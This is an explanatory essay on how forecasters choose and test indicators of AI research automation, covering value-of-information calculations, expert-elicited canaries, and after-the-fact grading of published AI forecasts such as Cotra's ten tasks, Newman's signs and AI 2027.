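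Comparing the change in an indicator with the change in the forecast can reveal that the rule linking them has changed without announcement. Another forecaster in the same discussion gave a median of about early 2031 for full automation of AI research. A reader calculated that the latest trend brought a one-month time horizon only about six months closer than in that forecaster's previous update, whereas the median had moved by two years. The forecaster attributed the difference to expecting faster progress, more acceleration from AI and a trend that steepens over time. These may be good reasons, but until the reader asked, nobody could see that they accounted for most of the change in the median.

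Probability theory supplies a test that needs no access to a forecaster's reasons. If she could predict that her next revision would be upwards, she should revise upwards now, so the direction of an honest forecaster's revisions is unpredictable. It follows that the squares of her revisions, including the final jump to 0 or 1 when the outcome becomes clear, should add up on average to

*p*(1 − *p*),

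where *p* is the probability she started with. For the official, who started at 20%, the figure is 0.16. If she moves to 64%, falls back to 33% and then sees her deadline pass without the milestone, her squared revisions add up to 0.40. One such case could be bad luck. If her totals were this high over many forecasts, she would be reacting to noise or would have started with poor probabilities. Totals that are consistently too low suggest the opposite fault, a series of small steps in the same direction by someone who is catching up slowly. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, suspected this fault when many forecasters shortened their timelines in late 2026. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he wrote that many of them seemed to be "fixing their failure to update previously".

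The test requires probabilities for a fixed event, not just medians. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives such probabilities. Its author started 2025 with a probability of about 25% that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and lowered it to about 15% after seeing that year's models. A reader asked the AI Futures Project for a similar record of how its whole probability distribution had changed. Asked about a related check, one of the project's forecasters agreed that another year of data should on average make the forecast less uncertain, "or else we're messing something up", but said that uncertainty could still grow if progress turned out slower than expected.

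None of these checks can show whether the right requirement is one year or three. The two figures lead to different forecasts of when the automated coder will arrive, and the forecaster will learn which figure was better only when it does. Until then, she can test them only through intermediate predictions, such as how much work agents should be able to take over at each time horizon.

### When developers aim at the indicator

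Choosing an indicator after the fact makes it look better than it ever was. This problem differs from Goodhart's law, which holds that a good indicator stops tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control.

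AI developers train their models to do well on tests because high scores attract customers, investors and staff, and this training makes a pass weaker evidence of progress. Suppose that models would pass a coding test with probability 0.9 if automated research is coming and 0.3 if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 3. If training raises those probabilities to 0.95 and 0.75, the ratio falls to about 1.3. A failure would still cut the odds of automated research to a fifth of their previous value, so a forecaster can still use the test as evidence against automated research after a pass has stopped being a useful sign of progress.

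The additional 32-point decline that McLean and Pontiff attribute to trading is the closest thing to a measurement of this process. The comparison is imperfect because investors who act on a predictor compete away the profit it pointed to, while developers who train for a test raise the score without changing the target. The effect in finance also varies widely. McLean and Pontiff cite research in which the returns to buying recent winners rose after an influential paper about them. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021), which replicated 72 predictors, found that those published more recently lost more of their performance, and that the year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation. Faster reactions by investors or more aggressive searching by researchers could produce that pattern.

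This does more harm the further the measure is from the target. If a company trains its models to do its researchers' actual work, success at that work is still progress towards automated research. A short test with automatic scoring leaves far more room for improvement that does not carry over to real research. OpenAI's figures for tasks completed by agents are in between, because they cover real work but researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If managers rewarded a high completion rate, researchers could raise it by delegating easier tasks.

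### Remedies

Dated public lists prevent a forecaster from adding an indicator after it has appeared or dropping one that failed, but readers can still choose among forecasters afterwards. If 500 people each publish eight random yes-or-no guesses, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them gets everything right, and newspapers will interview that person. The official should compare everyone who published a list at the time and read each list in full.

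Freezing the weights and thresholds in advance lets the set become outdated, as happened when railroad purchases stopped leading American recoveries. A forecaster can avoid most of this problem by revising her set while still publishing what the old version would have predicted. The AI Futures Project, for instance, could report the dates implied by a three-year and a one-year requirement side by side. Readers would then see how much of each change came from new data and how much from the new rule.

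Readers can use a log of rejected candidates to see how large the search was and which row of the first table applies. Each doubling of the number of candidates requires roughly one more correct prediction. A forecaster should use the log to discount her results, but she should not throw out everything that falls short. Chen and Zimmermann examine a well-known proposal to raise the standard of evidence for stock predictors. Under the proposal's own model, 81% of the results that met the old standard but failed the new one were real. The log's weakness is that it depends on honesty and memory. A forecaster who has read about AI for years has already discarded many indicators without formally testing them, and she could not list them.

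Held-out periods work well in finance, where Goyal and colleagues could wait for new returns and see which variables failed. For AI, a forecaster can choose indicators using data up to 2022 and test them on the years since, but, like Mitchell and Burns with their old recoveries, she already knows what happened. The test is also weak when the held-out period is short. A useless indicator has a 1 in 8 chance of being right about three further outcomes, so if a search turned up two such indicators, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes. A held-out period also works only once, because a forecaster who fails the test, adjusts her set and tries again on the same years is now fitting the set to those years. Only future data are securely held out, so this remedy is slow.

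Letting opponents pick the indicators addresses a forecaster's bias towards certain kinds of evidence, which the other remedies do not. Someone who expects a plateau would choose tasks she expects AI to still fail in two years, and someone who expects rapid progress would choose tasks she expects it to master. Both people are then judged on both lists. The argument for this is mainly about incentives, since neither side can stack the combined list in its own favour. Opponents can still share a blind spot, such as a preference for tasks that are easy to score, and either could fill a list with feats that nobody expects soon. Each should therefore state a probability for every item on both lists before the period begins, and they should drop the items on which they nearly agree.

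## Asking experts which indicators would change their minds

AI research has not yet been automated, so forecasters can't count how often a given indicator has preceded its automation. They can still ask experts what they would treat as an indicator. Dawes thought experts were good at choosing relevant variables even when they combined them badly, which is a reason to try this.

### Canaries

*Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020) proposed a method for finding early warnings of major advances in AI. Cremer and Whittlestone argued that expert surveys gave dates for advanced AI but left out what would change the experts' minds, and that people who tracked AI progress measured many things without working out which mattered most. Their method looks for "canaries", milestones that make many later milestones more likely. The name comes from the birds that warned coal miners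 of bad air.

In this method, researchers first interview experts to collect milestones. A group of experts then draws a causal map, with an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely. Finally, the group looks for the milestones with the most outgoing arrows. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) describes a fuller version that also counts bottlenecks, which are milestones that offer the only route to an important later one.

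They tried the method on "high-level machine intelligence", which they define as AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental skills needed for economically relevant tasks. They used interviews with 25 experts, 14 from machine learning and computer science and the rest from fields such as psychology, philosophy and neuroscience. The interviewer asked about the limits of deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, because researchers know the limits of their own methods better than they know the path to human-level AI. Cremer and Whittlestone turned the answers into 34 milestones, ranging from grammar to common sense and conscious perception. They identified two canaries in 2020 and added a third in 2021:

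- symbol-like representations, which separate an input into distinct, reusable parts and should help with grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory;
- flexible memory, the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge, which should help a system to keep learning as new data arrive;
- positing unobservables, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention, which should help with causal reasoning.

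Cremer and Whittlestone did not set a test or threshold for any of the three, so whether AI systems have met them is open to interpretation. Language models have arguably met the third, since they can discuss people's intentions. Flexible memory looks partly met. AI agents can save notes and look them up later, but participants in CSET's 2025 workshop still listed learning new facts and skills on the job among the abilities to watch for.

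Symbol-like representations are the hardest canary to judge. AI systems have reached some of the milestones these representations were supposed to make possible. GPT-3 wrote grammatical paragraphs in 2020, and an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Either the models had developed the representations without anyone noticing, or they managed grammar and mathematics some other way. In both cases the canary gave no warning, because people can test a model's grammar much more easily than they can inspect how it represents a sentence.

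The map is also weaker evidence than the interviews, because Cremer and Whittlestone drew it without the experts and describe it as one of many possible maps. The number of arrows also depends on how the experts worded their answers. The list uses each expert's own wording, so it includes both "continual learning" and "learning from dynamic data", which are nearly the same thing. Flexible memory has an arrow to each, and would have one fewer if the experts had used one term for both.

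Cremer and Whittlestone prefer a low threshold for calling something a canary, because they think a false alarm does less harm than a missed warning. They also accept that progress after a canary could be too fast to leave time to prepare. They say that only tracking the method's predictions would show how accurate it is, but they gave their own canaries no dates or probabilities to score.

### Putting a number on a change of mind

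McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people for *Conditional Trees*, a study released by the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2024. Twenty-one were experts on AI or its risks, and three were superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records. The study asked for probabilities as well as indicators of whether AI would cause human extinction before 2100. Extinction is a risk rather than an AI milestone, but the method would work for either.

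Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability for the target, then named an event that might happen by a certain year, usually 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewer repeated this for later years to build a "conditional tree" in which each branch leads to an updated probability. Interviewees competed for a $1,000 prize for the most valuable questions.

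The events had to be at least 10% likely, which limits how far any one of them can raise a forecast. For example, someone who gives the target a 1% chance cannot consistently say that an event with a 10% chance would raise the target's chance above 10%. Even so, the interviewers noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events.

The team turned the suggestions into 75 questions with resolution criteria. One is whether AI systems in some country will, by 2030, do things like freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

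To compare the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculate the value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change her probability for another. Let *p* be her current probability for the target and *c* her probability that the indicator appears. Her probability for the target becomes *p*₁ if it appears and *p*₀ if it does not. Then

value of information = *c* × *D*(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*p*₀, *p*),

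where *D* measures the distance between a new probability *q* and the old one:

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)].

Statisticians call *D* the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The value of information is also how much the forecaster expects the answer to improve her logarithmic score.

The most that any question could be worth is the value of learning the outcome itself, which is

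*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

Dividing the value of information by *H*(*p*) gives its percentage form, which is the share of her uncertainty she expects the question to remove. McCaslin and colleagues use this form because a forecaster who is nearly certain has little left to learn. Measured by *H*(*p*), someone at 17% has about 26 times as much uncertainty as someone at 0.25%.

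The official's time-horizon sign shows how the calculation works. She gave the target a 20% chance, and put the probability of the sign at 0.6 if the target is coming and 0.2 if it is not. The chance that the sign appears is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 28%. If it appears, her forecast rises to 0.12/0.28, or 43%. If it doesn't, her forecast falls to 0.08/0.72, or 11%. The value of information is

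0.28 × 0.134 + 0.72 × 0.028 ≈ 0.058.

Her maximum is 0.500, so she expects the sign to remove about 12% of her uncertainty.

A sign with a much higher likelihood ratio can be less useful. Suppose a leaked document would prove almost conclusively that automated research was close, but the chance of a leak is only 5% if it is close and 0.1% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 50, and a leak would raise the official's estimate from 20% to 93%. But she sees only about a 1% chance of a leak, so checking for one would reduce her uncertainty by less than 3% on average.

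### What the ratings showed

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each of the 75 questions. McCaslin and colleagues used these quick ratings to help choose a shortlist, and the same eight people then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They carefully rated 13 questions from the study and 10 popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

Nine of the study's 13 questions scored higher than all 10 popular questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the study's were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = .025). For questions about 2050 to 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

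The popular questions were an easy baseline to beat. McCaslin and colleagues chose them by the number of people who had answered them, and people answer questions for many reasons besides what the answers imply about extinction. Most of the study's own 13 questions had passed a filter, and the eight raters had helped with the filtering. The other two were picked at random from the half that had done worst in the quick ratings, and they finished 13th and 20th out of 23. Interviews alone may therefore produce a smaller advantage than interviews followed by filtering. McCaslin and colleagues also give good reasons for the percentage measure, but they developed it after collecting the data.

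Even the best questions removed little uncertainty. The top one, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and governments responding ineffectively, scored 6.3%, and the fifth scored 1.4%. The best popular question, about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of keeping superintelligent AI aligned with human intentions, scored 0.28%. A question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. This low score means only that these forecasters did not think the milestone was very informative about extinction. It could still be very informative about employment.

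### Where experts and superforecasters differed

McCaslin and colleagues also collected ratings from 11 experts worried about AI. These experts gave extinction an average probability of 16.8%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.25%. The table shows the number by which each group's probability would be multiplied if the event happened by 2030, so a figure below 1 means the probability would fall.

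| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems block many people's access to money, voting or movement | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| An AI system causes alarm by deceiving people | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Revenue from deep learning reaches a stated level | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| AI systems make purchases on their own | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harm. The experts were more interested than the superforecasters in advanced capabilities and in whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. McCaslin and colleagues picked two questions at random from the lower half, and one of them, the question about purchases, came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

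Both groups put the first event at the top of their 2030 lists, but it would not settle their disagreement. If the figures in the table are applied to the group averages, the event would raise the superforecasters' probability to about 3% and the experts' to about 32%. The experts' probability would then be about ten times the superforecasters', down from nearly 70 times, but the gap in percentage points would be wider. McCaslin and colleagues separately measure how much two people expect an answer to reduce their disagreement, which they call the "value of discrimination".

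The direction of an update can also be uncertain. A reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute why a warning shot would make experts more worried, since it might also prompt governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that in a related study, a group with many of the same people expected escalating warning shots to *lower* the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave. The warning shots in that study involved deaths or heavy damage, while the one the reader asked about involved blocked access to money and voting. The reversal may be due to the different wording or to which few experts answered.

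McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their samples were small, so one enthusiastic rater could raise a question's average. At least one person got little or no information from each question. They recruited the experts through personal recommendations, and 13 of the 21 they interviewed put the risk above 10%. Every rater was either a worried expert or a sceptical superforecaster, so the study can't show whether the groups differed because of their views on risk, their training or their forecasting skill. The tasks were also hard because they involved tiny probabilities and distant dates, and the method took a lot of work.

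### What AI researchers are watching for

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers a target much closer to the official's. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, including 11 who worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine in universities. They asked which milestones would signal a rapid acceleration, and often asked what would change the person's mind. Such milestones or evidence came up in 22 of the interviews.

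| Milestone | Times named | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding ability, including longer tasks | 8 | Writing 10,000 lines of code without an error |
| Demonstrations of independent research | 5 | Training a model with 7 billion parameters almost unaided |
| Growth in productivity | 3 | Companies no longer need human researchers |
| Measured gains for researchers who use AI | 3 | AI makes researchers ten times as productive |
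| Companies keep their best models to themselves | 2 | Only internal use of very advanced systems |

Field and colleagues also list the loss of any ability to understand how a model works, without giving a count.

The counts reflect which milestones came to mind, not how far each would move a forecast. For example, 17 participants described a path on which AI first becomes very good at programming and then takes over more of the research. Someone who already expects better coding will learn little from seeing it, but would learn a lot if coding progress stopped. Fifteen participants, many of them among the 17, distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Evidence about ideas could therefore be more informative, but few people suggested a way to observe it. One doctoral student proposed a test in which AI invents a new method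 for the later stages of training and shows that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters.

Some of the suggestions can be turned into predictions with dates. One company researcher wanted to know when AI would reach a 40-hour time horizon, and guessed that this would take five more doublings at four months each, which would be spring 2027. But success in mathematics competitions, which Field and colleagues count among the demonstrations, had already happened that summer, so it can explain why someone's view changed but can't serve as an advance test.

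Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Field alone developed the categories and sorted the answers, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. The official might also never see some of these signs. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models in-house if they could speed up AI research.

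### Indicators matched to disagreements

A list of indicators is more useful if readers know which question each one could help settle. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues includes a table that matches five kinds of indicator to the questions forecasters disagree about.

| Kind of indicator | What to monitor | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests where memorising does not help | Can current methods produce genuine reasoning? |
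| Research automation | The share of AI research that AI performs, and its part in new ideas | Will AI speed up its own development? |
| Economic utility | Productivity, and adoption beyond trial projects | How quickly will new abilities change the economy? |
| Investment in computing | The cost of training, and whether it still buys better models | Do current methods face diminishing returns? |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests related to cyberattacks, biology and autonomous operations | Can AI turn knowledge into dangerous action? |

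Language models drafted most of the review, so its factual claims need checking against other sources. Only one of the five descriptions of the current situation in the original table has a citation, and it is to Anthropic's description of its own model. The descriptions also date from early 2026 and may no longer hold. At that time, Sarma and colleagues put the best models well below experts on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

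The table implies that a large rise in FrontierMath scores would be evidence that current methods can produce genuine reasoning. But Sarma and colleagues do not say what score each side expects. Before using the table to forecast, the official would have to ask both sides for their probabilities.

Sarma and colleagues want the indicators to give officials a shared vocabulary and a structure for regular assessments. They advise against treating the indicators as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a policy. They argue that AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were supposed to last for years, and no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. They also say that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what a result means, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

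They object to automatic responses, since elsewhere in the review they recommend concrete triggers for *reassessing* a plan, such as AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Even this trigger would be hard to apply. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, which looks close to the trigger, but AI is much further from it if "research" includes deciding what to study. One participant in Field and colleagues' interviews described the same difficulty with "red lines", thresholds that should prompt a major response, saying that they match the danger people are worried about less closely as they become more concrete.

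The official can commit in advance to how much an indicator will change her probability estimate, and leave ministers free to decide how to respond to the new estimate.

### When experts are wrong about a sign

Every value of information in these ratings is calculated from the forecaster's own probabilities. Suppose the official is right that her time-horizon sign has a 0.6 chance of appearing if automated research is coming. She gives it a 0.2 chance of appearing otherwise, but the true figure is 0.5 because companies have trained their models on similar tasks. When the sign appears, she raises her forecast to 43%, although the correct figure is 23%.

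She expected the sign to improve her average logarithmic score from 0.500 to 0.442, where lower is better. With the true figure, her score would average 0.548, so she would do better to ignore the sign. Her value-of-information calculation would still show 12%, because it doesn't depend on what happens in the world.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, once their questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would. That would test how well forecasters predict their own changes of mind. A forecaster could pass even if the indicators had nothing to do with the target. The interviews and ratings measure which indicators experts expect to find informative, and outcomes are needed to test whether those indicators predict the target.

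## Published AI checklists compared with what happened

A forecaster who publishes a list of signs in advance may still have a lot of freedom in deciding whether each one has appeared. For several AI lists published since 2020, those decisions are enough to determine whether the forecaster did well or badly.

### Ten tasks for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI timelines, published a list of ten tasks on the blog Planned Obsolescence and gave a probability for each, which few others have done. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing each of the first five by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. Her follow-up (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviews all ten as of 13 August.

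| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win as often as a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
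| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Probably done | Make a long text game as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Four tasks are in doubt: the party, the short video, the visual novel and the paper. Each task that turns out the way Cotra thought more likely adds 0.04 (0.2²) to her total Brier score, and each that turns out the other way adds 0.64 (0.8²). If the other harder tasks stay undone, her average score depends on how one judges these four.

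| Reading | Done | Not done | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindest | Party, video, novel | Paper | 0.04 |
| Cotra's own leanings | Video, novel, paper | Party | 0.16 |
| Harshest | Paper | Party, video, novel | 0.28 |

A forecaster who said 50% to everything would score 0.25, so the same ten forecasts can look excellent or worse than guessing. Cotra should have expected the middle score, 0.16, if her probabilities were right (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16). A score of 0.04 would suggest she had been too cautious.

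Cotra would not be very surprised if AI also made the festival-quality film by December. Making the film would not raise the harshest score, because a system that can make it can almost certainly make the short video, so at most one of the two can count against her. All these scores are provisional because her deadline is 31 December.

The dispute over the mathematics paper is about what Cotra meant by "write a paper", the wording she used in January. In the months before her review, AI agents found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers verified them. Cotra announced that her forecast had failed. Several people replied that AI agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. She considers the task done "in spirit" because she had been thinking mostly about the mathematics. Whether the task counts as done changes her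 average by 0.06.

She also made smaller changes to her standards. For Pokémon, she compared the computing power the AI used with a rough estimate for a child's brain, which she had not mentioned in January. For Slay the Spire 2, her January standard was a top player's win rate, but in August she quoted it as the win rate of a top player with 50 hours of practice. Neither change affects the result. One model finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, which is not far from a child's time. At Slay the Spire 2, agents won six of ten runs at the easiest level and none of the 21 runs two levels higher.

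Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she expected. This is an impression, because she set one deadline for all ten tasks and gave no expected dates within the year. The number of tasks completed doesn't clearly support her conclusion either. Her probabilities implied about five successes by December, and the count is three on the strictest reading and five on the most generous.

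Cotra's January post also includes a forecast much closer to the official's target, a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. In August she wrote that faster progress on the ten tasks should not automatically raise that probability. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. People she respected had also told her in January that her forecasts were too bullish.

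She gave three even more extreme events probabilities between 0.5% and 5%. If none of the four long shots happens, scoring them along with the ten tasks improves her middle score from 0.16 to 0.12. The official should therefore score such long shots separately.

### A list for telling fast progress from slow

*Are we on the brink of AGI?* (Steve Newman, January 2025) describes the fastest and slowest paths to AGI that Newman could defend. He defined AGI as AI that can replace people at a reasonable cost in more than 95% of economic activity. The version of the essay titled *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* lists about ten publicly observable signs. On the fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of them in 2025 and on "more or less all of them" in 2026.

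He gave no probabilities and few thresholds, so the verdicts in the table are rough. The evidence comes mainly from Cotra's August review, OpenAI's figures for its agents, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

| Sign | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models keep improving | The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 41% in about a year; AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad | Yes |
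| Their training methods extend to tasks without clear answers | Cotra still finds AI agents' writing poor | Little sign |
| AI works with information scattered across a company | Coding agents make large changes to software on their own | Yes, in software |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and is harder to trick | Cotra expects poor reliability and judgement to defeat agents planning a wedding | Partly, at best |
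| Many people use agents | Coding agents spread quickly; general "personal assistant" agents struggled in 2025 | Partly |
| People give AI longer tasks | OpenAI's agents complete a growing share of research tasks that take four to eight hours | Yes, in research and software |
| Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts | The annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025 | Partly |
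| A larger model brings broad gains, preferably in 2025 | The AI Futures Project doubts that any 2025 training run was much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 | Probably not in 2025 |
| Spending on data centres keeps multiplying | Growth in computing power has roughly matched an aggressive forecast | Yes |
| One breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models | Researchers have published methods for continuous learning, but none has had a comparable effect | Not clearly |

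Four signs have appeared, three have partly appeared and three are weak or missing. This is less than Newman expected on the fast path, but the total is a poor guide because some signs fit both paths. In his slow scenario, reasoning models also get "ever-more-impressive results" on FrontierMath, though the gains stay limited to self-contained problems with clear answers. The rise in mathematics scores is therefore only a little more likely on the fast path than on the slow one, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

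The evidence on agents is more useful. On the slow path, Newman expected agents to give mostly poor results in 2025 and commentators to still be waiting for the "Year of the Agent" well after 2030. Coding agents have already done much better. Opinions also changed quickly. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026).

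The missing signs are evidence against the fast path. Newman thought that AGI within three or four years would need about one breakthrough a year, probably including one that lets AI keep learning from experience. It would also need AI to handle messy problems that are inseparable from their real-world context. If neither has appeared, progress has probably been faster than his slow path but narrower than his fast one. He described the slow path as a lower bound, so beating it is only modest evidence that AGI is near.

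Newman's most important indicator was how much AI speeds up AI research, and he doubted outsiders would be able to see it. On the slow path, he expected AI to double the speed of the researchers looking for breakthroughs. The AI Futures Project reports a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff put their typical coding speed-up at twofold. It argues that the gain for research as a whole must be much smaller, because experiments also need computing power. On this measure, the evidence at the start of 2026 was still compatible with the slow path.

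### AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, its scenario for a rapid rise to superintelligence. Early in 2026, the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by comparing the pace of actual events with the predicted pace. A score of 50% means that events moved half as fast as predicted.

Progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of what the scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

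The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, and the group did not want these to dominate the result, so it averaged within categories first and got between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July 2026 the group revised its estimate of the pace to "more like 75%", a new estimate separate from the earlier 75% mean.

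The choice of baseline matters just as much for the time horizon. The group's forecasting model implied a central path for the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and METR's measurements moved along it at 104% of the predicted pace. But the graph that the group published with AI 2027 contained an error and showed a steeper path, and the same measurements moved at only 66% of that path's pace. The 104% figure is better for judging whether the model was right, and the 66% figure for holding the group to what it published.

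The lowest grade went to uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI software research. In his newsletter, Second Thoughts, Newman called it the most important part of the forecast and reported it as only 17% of what the group had predicted. In the comments, two members of the group objected that he had misread the number. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in April 2025, so the whole line had moved down while its slope stayed about the same.

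To use invented numbers, suppose the group estimated in April that AI made research 1.3 times as fast and predicted 1.5 times by December, but later decided that the true figures were 1.1 in April and 1.3 in December. The speed-up would have grown by 0.2, as predicted, but comparing the December figure with the original April estimate would show no growth. Newman corrected his post, although the group had still been wrong about how useful AI was in early 2025, as one of its members accepted.

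The AI Futures Project also used the grade to adjust its forecast. If events continue at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This calculation assumes that if benchmarks and revenue are 35% slower than in the scenario, later events will be too. A reader of Second Thoughts questioned that assumption, arguing that progress in AI 2027 is fairly ordinary until early 2027 and then accelerates sharply, so matching the ordinary part is little evidence for the acceleration.

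*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, has the same structure. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that superintelligence could follow within a few years. An outside scorecard from two years later covers eight of his claims. It lists three as on track: growth in computing power and algorithms, investment in data centres, and models that outperform college graduates at knowledge work. It lists two as still open, including AGI by 2027, and two as too early to grade.

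The grader marked only one claim wrong, that openly available models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret algorithms. By mid-2026, open models from Chinese companies were about three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. This verdict also depends on how the claim is read, because Aschenbrenner was right if he meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary. The grader chose the broader meaning because the essay's policy advice depends on it, and said in advance that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models would be reason to reconsider the verdict.

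Two of the three successes concern inputs that rise together, and they say little about whether more computing power leads to AGI by 2027.

### Canaries and a bet

In February 2020 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that people need not worry about superintelligence until certain "canaries", or warning signs, had appeared. *New article from Oren Etzioni* (Englander, 2020) summarises Etzioni's four canaries. They had no dates or probabilities, and neither did the canaries Cremer and Whittlestone proposed the same year.

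- **Limited Turing tests.** Etzioni told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa did not know. He would have counted a substantive conversation on a rich topic as a collapse, and current chatbots can hold one.
- **Self-driving cars.** Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but Etzioni required human-level driving, including in unusual situations. This canary is weakened at most.
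- **AI doctors.** AI can answer many medical questions, but no system does a doctor's whole job across unexpected circumstances.
- **Formulating learning problems.** Etzioni wanted AI to identify a problem, decide what to learn and collect the data. Agents now do parts of this, although OpenAI says people still set its research priorities.

The conversation canary had arguably collapsed by the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Four years later, nobody can say whether it was an early warning or a false alarm, because Etzioni did not say how soon human-level AI should follow. He did say that a collapse would leave "ample time" to prepare. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a rebuttal posted soon after his article, found this inconsistent, because if the canaries show that human-level AI is close, anyone who waits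 for them to collapse has little time left. A commenter added that GPT-2 had already raised the best language-model score from 63% to 71% on one test Etzioni mentioned, where people score about 92%.

A bet between two people who disagree avoids some of these problems. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, have bet on how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a major scientific discovery. Both men agreed to the list, and one of them will have lost by the deadline. But a bet on the total produces only one result, so the official would learn much more from the probability each man gives to each task.

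### A countdown without a rule

*Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a web page by the AI consultant Alan Thompson, gives a single percentage. It stood at 94% in July 2025 and 98% in July 2026.

Thompson does not say what the percentage measures. It might be a share of the distance to AGI, but the page defines AGI both as performance at the level of an average human and as being at least as good as any human in practically every field, and those targets could be many years apart. It isn't a probability, because it has no date attached. It also isn't a share of completed items, like the score that Hendrycks and co-authors gave GPT-5, because there is no fixed list that adds up to 100.

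There is also no rule for when the figure should change. In the first half of 2026, Thompson logged six advances in robotics and left the figure at 97%. In July he raised it to 98% for Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb and 36% of attempts to screw one in. A forecaster who had the news in advance could not have predicted which announcement would add a point.

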